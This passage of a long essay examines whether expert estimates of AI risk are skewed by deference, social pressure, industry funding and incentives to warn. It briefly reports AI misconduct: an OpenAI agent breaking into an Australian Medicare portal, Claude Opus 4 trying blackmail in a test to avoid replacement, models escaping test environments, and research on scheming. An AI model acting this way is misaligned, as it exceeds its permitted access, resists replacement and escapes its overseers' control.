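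Her complaint about deference matters more for forecasts. She writes that effective altruists raise their estimates of extreme events because other members have made extreme predictions. One commenter replied that this isn't obviously wrong, since effective altruists are often the people who have studied such events most. That is a defense of each person's decision to defer, but an outsider who later counts their opinions still can't treat them as independent.

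For example, suppose three experts separately estimate a risk at 2%, 10% and 30%. They compare notes, and each moves halfway to the average of 14%, which gives 8%, 12% and 22%. Each may now have a better estimate. But an outsider who hears only the new figures will think that three experts independently put the risk at 8% or more, when one originally said 2%.

The same commenter went through nine of the complaints in Cremer's essay and agreed outright with three, including that people defer to leaders without checking whether the leaders know better. Another commenter thought deference was much more common on the edges of the movement than among people working directly on its problems. If that is right, specialists' errors may be less correlated than a survey of ordinary members would suggest.

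A later series of posts by effective altruists, which includes *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, argues that the term "value-alignment" hides an orthodoxy that goes well beyond wanting to do good. But the philosophical essay *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* reports that good-faith criticism is very well received on the movement's forum, and cites $100,000 in prizes for it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave prizes for essays about AI risk itself, including one arguing that the chance of deceptive AI arising by default was below 1%.

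Few movements pay people to criticize them, so the prizes are evidence that effective altruists don't reject all criticism. The prizes are weaker evidence about the kind of disagreement that worried Cremer, who accepted that the community enjoys small disputes but thought it struggled with objections to its basic assumptions. The judges are usually members of the community or people it trusts, so an objection that all of them find obviously misguided is unlikely to win.

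### Pressure from colleagues and funders

Some people who shared Cremer's worries told her they had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She had a similar experience when she and Luke Kemp, who also studied existential risk, wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines hopes of transforming humanity through technology with a strong focus on the very long-term future. Few people hold these views, and Cremer and Kemp thought such a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide for everyone which risks matter most.

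When the paper came out, its authors described losing friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some colleagues feared that funders close to effective altruism would stop supporting the authors or their institutions.

This account comes only from the authors, and some of the colleagues who advised them against publishing may simply have thought the paper was bad. But a fear of losing money has nothing to do with a paper's quality, and it can silence people even if the funders would never have punished them. The paper was mainly about methods, values and who gets to decide, and it didn't argue that AI is safe, so the episode is clearer evidence of pressure on critics of the movement than of pressure on people with low estimates of the risk.

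If such pressure affects people with low estimates, it will make the field look more united than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 specialists privately think the danger is exaggerated, and half of those 30 keep quiet. An outsider will hear from 85 people, of whom 15 (18%) are doubters, although the true share is 30%.

Social pressure can also change what people believe, as Sempere suspected it had in the Bay Area. He was uneasy about rationality workshops too. Someone who spends several days learning thinking techniques from people they admire could easily absorb their opinions about AI as well. In the LessWrong census, however, only 18 of 269 people (7%) had attended a full workshop, so workshops can't explain what most of the site's users believe. They may have had more influence on specialists, who are more likely to have belonged to the same social circles as the instructors.

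Some of the pressure favours low estimates. After a 2021 survey of specialists, one person recalled feeling uneasy about answering an earlier, apparently anonymous survey, in which they gave a 65% probability to outcomes that they expected reputable effective altruists to put at only 10%. The organiser of the 2021 survey suspected that people sound like sober scientists when they call a disaster unlikely but worth preventing, and like doomsday prophets when they call it likely.

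If people hide low estimates from pessimistic colleagues and high estimates from everyone else, the published estimates will cluster around whatever number seems respectable. Agreement would then be less informative, but we couldn't tell from this whether the respectable number was too high or too low.

### A shared culture, or a shared ideology?

Sociologists have long studied how the members of a field decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) did this for AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with common values and methods, and that four activities hold it together:

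- online forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

They ask the reader to imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In their spare time the student reads safety papers on the same forums. Most of what this student knows about AI risk has come through one community, though nobody has deceived them. The example also complicates the defence based on prizes, because a competition can attract criticism while its entrants still learn from it which questions the community considers important.

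The study explains how errors could spread, but it doesn't show that there are any. Karin Knorr Cetina, the sociologist who developed the idea of an epistemic culture, applied it to particle physics and molecular biology. Physicists also train together, read the same papers and compete for the same grants, but their agreement about the mass of the electron is still excellent evidence.

One difference is that physicists fairly often learn from experiments or observations that they are wrong. Another is that they submit their work to journals whose reviewers they may never have met, whereas much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong or its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join. Publishing this way lets good ideas spread in days instead of months, but the people checking an argument often share its author's assumptions.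 The publication Transformer quotes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the research claiming to find scheming, and that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It compares this with 1970s research on apes and language, whose enthusiasts saw more in the animals' signs than was there.

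Other critics concentrate on what the community believes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, writing in the same journal issue as Ahmed and colleagues, trace the effort to build human-level AI to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, their followers hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits and fill the universe with flourishing life. Gebru and Torres link these ideologies historically to eugenics, and think the ideologies distract from the harm AI companies are doing now.

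The two communities do have some of these hopes. In the LessWrong census, 5% had arranged or were arranging to have their bodies frozen after death in case future medicine could revive them, and another 20% wanted to but hadn't got round to it. But it isn't clear why such hopes would lead anyone to overestimate the danger of AI. Someone who wants technology to abolish death has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon and to believe it will be safe. Gebru and Torres themselves include in the bundle both people who are racing to build such systems and people who fear them. A shared ideology does more to explain why both groups believe AI will become enormously powerful than why one of them fears it. Recent progress has made that shared belief look much less eccentric.

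Critics have rivals and commitments too. Many belong to the side of the debate that Bristow and colleagues describe as concerned with AI's immediate harms, which competes with the other side for public attention. The introduction to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast with Ahmed, Torres and two contributors to the issue, includes a broader complaint that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If so, the AI researchers who disagree with risk specialists aren't fully independent judges either.

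#### Converts from outside

The best-known reply to these critics is that some eminent people became worried without belonging to either community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had previously thought machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Bengio changed his mind about the same time, after seeing what ChatGPT could do, and has since moved much of his research to AI safety.

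Both men had spent decades on this technology and had good reason to hope it was harmless, so neither motivated reasoning nor self-selection into AI safety explains their change of mind well. Their opinions are also very informative. By the formula above, if specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, one equally accurate outsider adds almost a third as much information as the whole field.

However, Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues, so they probably don't count as two independent outsiders, and they had been hearing specialists' arguments for years. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, knows just as much about neural networks and thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio without mentioning LeCun is cherry-picking. Cremer, in a comment on her own essay, gave Bengio as an example of someone so admired that many people would follow if he changed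 his mind. If people became worried because Bengio did, their agreement adds very little evidence beyond his own opinion.

A broad survey is more informative than a few famous names. In AI Impacts' survey, even the AI researchers who said they had given the subject little thought had a median estimate of 5%, and few of them can have got that figure by spending years on LessWrong. This suggests that the basic concern doesn't depend on the effective altruist and rationalist communities.

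### How much do specialists disagree?

Specialists often disagree about AI risk, which suggests they aren't merely repeating one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI systems with the wrong goals taking control. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that outsiders may not realise how divided the field is. Ordinary LessWrong users also disagree widely. In the 2024 census, the middle half of their estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe ran from 10% to 65%.

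This rules out everyone copying one guru's number, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent, because people can disagree and still share a mistake. Ten thermometers on a sunny wall might read anywhere from 28 to 34 degrees when the air is at 20. The differences between the readings show how much the instruments vary, but not that the sun has heated them all. Similarly, one specialist might say 10% and another 65% because they disagree about how hard it is to control AI, while both rely on the same mistaken belief about how quickly it will become powerful.

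#### One institute against the rest

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people at leading organisations concerned with AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and how likely this was to happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, and 27 of them named their employer.

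| Average answer (median in brackets) | MIRI staff | Staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 22 |
| Future drastically worse through too little safety research | 70% (80%) | 19% (10%) |
| Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what was intended | 80% (70%) | 28% (26%) |

On the question about safety research, one respondent answered 1.9% and another 98%. The respondents disagreed this widely even though they read one another's work and often know each other socially. Even Bensinger had overestimated their agreement. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the probability above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents he checked (58%) did, and he published the failed prediction along with the results.

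But much of this disagreement is between one workplace and the others. If colleagues converge on a common view, the 27 people who named an employer count as far fewer than 27 independent opinions. They came from only five organisations, so in the extreme case, where colleagues all think alike, they would count as five.

The table can't show whether working at MIRI makes people pessimistic, because two different processes would produce the same results. An employee who hears the arguments of Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, every week may come to accept them. But people who already accept them are also more likely to apply for a job there, and MIRI is more likely to hire them.

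The gap may also be partly due to who replied. Seventeen of the people who received the questions worked at MIRI, but only five respondents said they did. If the other 12 would have averaged 19% on the safety research question, like staff elsewhere, the average for all 17 would be about 34%, not 70%. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the 12 may have replied without naming their employer, and respondents who named none gave fairly high answers. Bensinger also pointed out that respondents knew he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, which may have influenced their answers.

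A similar study from the same year, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, found lower figures, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format also differed. Respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Still, anyone who quotes "what AI safety researchers think" should say which organisations those researchers work for.

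MIRI's staff don't account for the worry among specialists in general, though. Without them, the median answer to Bensinger's question about safety research was still 10%, and people at organizations with quite different outlooks, including OpenAI, took the possibility seriously.

Researchers could separate the influence of a workplace from selection by following people who change jobs. Specialists move between organisations fairly often, so a survey could ask a few hundred of them for an estimate of AI risk every six months and record where they work. If people who join a pessimistic institute already gave high estimates in their old jobs, the institute is mostly attracting pessimists. If their estimates rise after they arrive, while those of their former colleagues stay the same, the new workplace is probably changing their minds. People who leave the institute would be even more informative,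 because an opinion based on good evidence should persist after they move.

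## Do AI developers gain by playing the danger down?

A company that sells AI may attract optimists or produce them, just as a pessimistic institute may attract or produce pessimists. Its staff also have a financial reason for optimism, because many of them own shares that would probably lose value if governments decided that AI was very dangerous. This gives developers a motive to play the danger down, but it doesn't show that they do so, or that they are insincere when they sound reassuring.

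### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Yampolskiy calls developers' conflict of interest "unquestionable". Their careers, funding, reputations and stock options all depend on being free to build AI, so they would stand to lose by admitting that the product might be unsafe. They may also fear that accepting outside reviews would lead to more restrictions and eventually a ban on their research. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better. Yampolskiy also reports that after a paper came out on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers told its authors they were worried about the effect on AI research and its funding.

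By Thompson's definition, the conflict of interest clearly exists. But Yampolskiy assumes part of what he needs to show when he defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt about the scientific consensus on AI risk. The consensus he has in mind is largely that of the AI safety community, whose members joined partly because they were worried.

Seth Baum was more cautious in 2018, seeing only hints of politicised scepticism in the debate about superintelligent AI. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. The tobacco industry developed the usual method of politicised scepticism in the 1950s, when it promoted the idea that the science was unsettled so that regulation would seem premature. Other industries later did the same with acid rain and climate change. Sceptics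 of AI risk weren't running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects trying to build AI with general abilities dismissed the risks.

But he thought the method would work unusually well for AI if companies tried it. The people who understand the technology best also build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had been in charge of finding out whether it causes cancer. Many computer scientists were sceptical without any industry money, partly because exaggerated predictions had led to funding cuts in their field. Companies could quote them as independent experts. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people learn about AI.

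In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the same comparison with a quiz. They print three statements that the evidence is too weak to justify action, and ask which came from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, which from a 1990 paper on climate change and which from a 2024 letter about an AI bill. The answers are hard to guess. But a company with a harmless product would also ask for evidence before regulation. Mobile phone makers long said that research didn't show their phones caused brain cancer, and later studies have mostly supported them. The tobacco comparison persuades people largely because we know that cigarettes kill, but people disagree about whether AI is similarly dangerous.

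### How a stake could change a judgement

The wish to sell products probably has little influence on AI developers' opinions, at least about existential risk. A hospital may refuse to buy an AI system that leaks patients' records, but it has little reason to refuse one because a later system might end the world.

The threat of regulation gives developers a stronger reason to doubt the danger. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of her employer's shares, and a strict safety law would cut their price by 20%. She would lose $1 million if legislators took the danger seriously enough to pass it. Even if she never lies, this could lead her to look harder for flaws in alarming studies than in reassuring ones, as Kunda's coffee drinkers did.

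Legal liability can discourage a company from investigating the dangers of its products. If an internal memo predicts an accident and the accident then happens, the victims' lawyers can use the memo to show that the company knew of the risk. A company may therefore prefer not to run some tests, or not to write down the results.

Careers and self-image matter too. People who decide that their employer is endangering the world may resign, leaving less worried colleagues to win promotion and speak for the company. Those who stay may find their work easier to live with if they think the danger is small. But they can also believe that AI is very dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that their own company will be more careful than the others. In that case, their personal stake distorts their opinion of their employer without lowering their estimate of the risk.

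Developers also control most of the evidence. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model or read the results of internal tests. Suppose a company runs 20 tests, gets 16 reassuring results and four alarming ones, and publishes all the reassuring results but only one of the alarming ones. Even outsiders who reason perfectly could then underestimate the danger, because only one in 17 of the results they see is alarming (6%), when the true share is 20%.

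### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that money affects research comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. That gap is much smaller than the one in the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cites.

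The bias was also hard to spot, because sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Only four papers had usable figures on harmful side effects, the closest parallel to AI risk, and that was too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

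The tobacco industry had a far larger effect. A European Environment Agency chapter lists the industry's methods, which included suppressing unfavourable research and trying to change the standards for good science. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, in the BMJ, reports that Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. The odds of a review calling it harmless were 88 times as high if its authors had links to the industry. A ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in percentages. For example, if 10% of independent reviews called passive smoking harmless (odds of 1 to 9), odds 88 times as high would be 88 to 9, or about 91% of the industry-linked reviews.

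One likely reason for the difference is that someone running a drug trial has to follow a plan and count the results, while someone writing a review can decide which studies to believe. Estimates of extinction risk depend on the author's judgment at least as much as reviews do, so money could have a large effect on them.

Industry-sponsored studies don't always favor the product, though. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of these cholesterol drugs found larger benefits when industry had not paid for them. Perhaps a company that must decide whether to fund expensive human trials wants to know early if a drug is useless. An AI developer could likewise want to know whether a model is dangerous, since the model will run on its own computers, and still prefer the public to hear a reassuring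 answer.

#### Toxicologists and their employers

Surveys of toxicologists come closer to AI risk, because they asked experts for opinions instead of counting trial results. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared American toxicologists with the public. A shorter version of the study, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes an "affiliation bias" among the 170 toxicologists: those who worked for industry considered chemicals more benign. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) give the American figures by employer in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, along with a British survey of 312 toxicologists. These are the shares who agreed with two statements:

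| Statement | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same statement (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

The British figures look like motivated reasoning by industry toxicologists, although government toxicologists, who had no commercial interest in chemicals, shifted in the same direction. Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, until the statement mentioned evidence of cancer. Their agreement then fell by 22 percentage points, compared with 15 points among government toxicologists and hardly any change among academics.

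The British gap between industry and academia on cancer is also small enough to be due to chance, since the survey had only about 116 industry respondents and 82 academics. The makeup of the two groups could contribute to it too. Women generally rated risks higher than men, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. Someone who thinks chemicals are mostly harmless is also presumably more willing to work for a chemical company.

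### Lobbying and elections

Developers try to prevent or weaken regulation. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) describes how Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. Anthropic was less hostile. It asked for changes, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

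By 2026 the industry was also spending heavily on elections. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reports that backers of OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were funding super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Sledge (2026), who tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company.

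Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent about $21.3 million of that on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. Bores had written an AI regulation bill as a member of New York's state assembly. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke donor disclosure rules.

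Not all of the $50.7 million was spent against regulation. Public First supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in Public First's network. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs still lost in November.

The spending is good evidence that some investors and executives expect regulation to be costly, but weaker evidence that they are hiding what they know about the danger. Someone who sincerely thought that fifty different sets of state rules would do more harm than good might fund the same campaigns. The campaigns also may not be what Baum calls politicised scepticism, which involves spreading doubt about the risk itself, because a campaign can defeat a candidate without mentioning extinction.

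Industry ties can also affect the policy debate in ways that readers don't notice. Casper and colleagues examined an article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence. Five of them, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A note added after publication said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but still didn't name them. The authors may have been sincere and their argument may be right, but readers needed to know about the affiliations to decide how carefully to check it.

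### What staff may say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised. The company said it had never taken away anyone's earned shares, and it released former staff from the terms. Anthropic then admitted that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

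In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from acts that weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to set up anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect people who go public after other routes have failed.

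Non-disparagement clauses affect what outsiders hear, because an employee who thinks OpenAI is careful can say so freely, while one who thinks it is reckless may have to give up a fortune to say so. The clauses don't show that OpenAI had anything terrible to hide, since they are fairly common in business, including at companies whose products are harmless. Thirteen people is a tiny share of the two companies' staff, but under such terms you can't conclude much from the silence of the rest.

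### A breach that took nearly three months to report

Developers are often the first to learn about their systems' failures, so they can choose when to tell others. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct a 2026 case that shows how long disclosure can take.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told the government 29 days after that, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public.

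The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was far too slow, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman didn't mention the breach.

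Only the 29 days could have been a deliberate delay, since OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach before August. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, or it may just have been slow. The Australian government, which had no product to protect, took nine days after the email to inform its own prime minister's office. If OpenAI had been determined to hide its failures, it could also have said nothing, because the agency responsible for the portal doesn't seem to have noticed the breach.

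But the case does show why a company might be tempted to say nothing. The report led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the argument for AI safety legislation in 2027. A developer that keeps quiet avoids all this unless someone finds out. In 2023, for example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues note, never published a report on its cause.

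### What executives say

The leaders of AI companies disagree in public about how dangerous their technology is. Lovely collected many of their statements, as did AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. These are typical examples:

| Executive | Company | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" (2023) |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Sees no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity (2017) |
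| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | "In the middle" on existential risk, which needs more research (2018) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Has never worried about the technology (2023) |

AI Impacts warns that collections like this have a strong selection bias, and statements by Microsoft's Satya Nadella show why. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened. In June he said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, quickly or otherwise. Someone compiling quotes could make him sound concerned or relaxed by choosing one interview over the other.

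Still, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all taken extinction seriously, while most leaders of the older technology giants have dismissed it or avoided the subject. Financial interest doesn't explain this difference very well. Nvidia has made enormous profits from AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on it even more, because they have little else to sell. Self-selection probably explains more. Most leaders of the older companies took up AI as one more product, whereas the founders of the other three were working towards human-level AI when most people thought it was a fantasy, and some of them chose to do so partly because they expected it to be dangerous.

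A more informative test is whether the same person's statements change as the stakes rise. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when OpenAI had become a large business, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI mentioned job disruption but not extinction. Amodei also published a long, hopeful essay that year, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes this to pressure on both men from investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation as their companies grew.

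That is plausible, but as Lovely concedes, their opinions may have changed for better reasons. Someone who in 2015 feared machines that ignored human wishes might have been reassured when ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. The trend hasn't been steady either. In September 2025, when Anthropic was worth several times as much as a year earlier, Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. If a growing company simply made its leader more reassuring, he should have said something milder. (Warnings can also be good for business, which complicates matters further.)

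There is some direct evidence of political motives. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. But he also seems to have thought the warnings were silly, so his commercial reason for wanting Musk to tone them down doesn't show that he was insincere.

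### What the companies' researchers believe

A company's public position may come from its lawyers and lobbyists, so it is poor evidence of what its researchers think. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the basic findings of climate science while the company publicly cast doubt on them. There was a similar but milder split over Senate Bill 1047, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including those three, signed a public letter supporting the bill. The signatories were a self-selected minority, but they show that a company can lobby against a safety law that some of its own experts want.

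Surveys are a better guide to what researchers believe than public statements are, because respondents don't have to defend their employer's position. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among both industry and academic researchers. If working in industry made people much less worried, you would expect the industry estimate to be lower.

This is good evidence against a large effect of employment on belief, but it could easily miss a smaller one. So many people answer exactly 5% that two groups can have the same median even if one is somewhat more worried. "Industry" also includes people at companies that would gain nothing from weak AI regulation. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that most academic computer scientists have received money from large technology companies or worked for them, so academics aren't a neutral comparison group. If funding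 had reassured both groups equally, their medians would still match.

A sharper test would compare employees of the same company. Two engineers who joined a year apart may do the same job but own very different amounts of stock, because the share price rose in between. An anonymous survey could ask several hundred employees what their shares are worth and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If those with the most valuable shares gave lower estimates than similar colleagues, money would be a likely cause. Researchers would still need to allow for differences in seniority and for people who had resigned.

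Developers also publish results that make their own products look dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer when a test scenario led it to expect that the engineer would replace it. Tobacco companies, by contrast, did not publish their evidence that smoking caused cancer. The contrast is limited, though, because developers still decide which tests to run and which results to release, and a failure in an invented scenario is less embarrassing than one that harms a customer. We can tell from their reports that they don't suppress everything, but not how much they leave out.

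Money also doesn't explain why some independent academics are sceptical. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, which invests in AI companies. Casado argues that governments should wait until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton academics who often criticise the industry for exaggerating what its products can do. They likewise think that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates of the risk. Rejecting the case for waiting because investors like it would leave these academics' argument unanswered.

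Money can still affect how often people hear an argument. Baum pointed out that companies can make political use of sincere scepticism. If an industry pays to publicise the sceptics it agrees with and ignores equally capable experts who are worried, the public will hear a distorted sample of expert opinion, even if every expert is independent.

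## Who gains when AI is described as dangerous?

Several AI developers talk constantly about the dangers of their product, though you would expect an industry that wants to avoid regulation to keep quiet about them. Many critics conclude that the warnings must benefit the developers. Some say the same of risk specialists, whose careers depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

### Four ways to profit from a warning

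Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, listed most of the possible motives for calling AI dangerous in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch.

AI companies can gain because warnings about AI also work as advertising. Saying that a technology could destroy the world suggests that it is worth a lot of money, and Andrew Ng says some entrepreneurs have used that idea to interest investors. Warnings also attract attention for little money and let a company present its own product as the safe one.

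Critics also point to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release models for anyone to download. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the critics' view that regulation makes experiments with new models so expensive that today's rich companies never face real competition. For example, safety rules that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but would bankrupt most start-ups. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that the fear of superintelligence is already consolidating the AI industry.

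Ng's list leaves out the charge that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this charge in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She points out that armies already use AI systems to kill people.

The remaining charge is that specialists gain jobs, grants and standing by describing AI as dangerous. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that ignores its aviation safety experts and instead pays new graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" vast sums to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Ng describes a subtler process, in which someone gives a mild warning, enjoys the attention, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it.

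A company would find it hard to pursue all these aims with the same warning. A company that wants to distract people needs them to talk about extinction and do nothing, while one that wants to capture regulation needs legislators to be frightened enough to burden its competitors but not enough to ban its own products. Evidence for one accusation can therefore be evidence against another.

Ng has interests too. He runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, sits on Amazon's board and tells his readers that he strongly supports open-source AI, which safety rules might restrict. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about whether a policy is good. His list of motives is best read as a set of hypotheses, since the letter offers little evidence of how common each one is.

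### A resignation and a backlash

In September 2026, all four charges came up within a few weeks. Concern had already been growing inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

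On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Coxon denied they were a "marketing stunt".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning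 superintelligence.

Some people were immediately suspicious of Coxon's posts. The researcher Parker Thayer found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had spread them in the first few minutes, and he took this to be the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that the groundwork for a "psy op" went back a long time.

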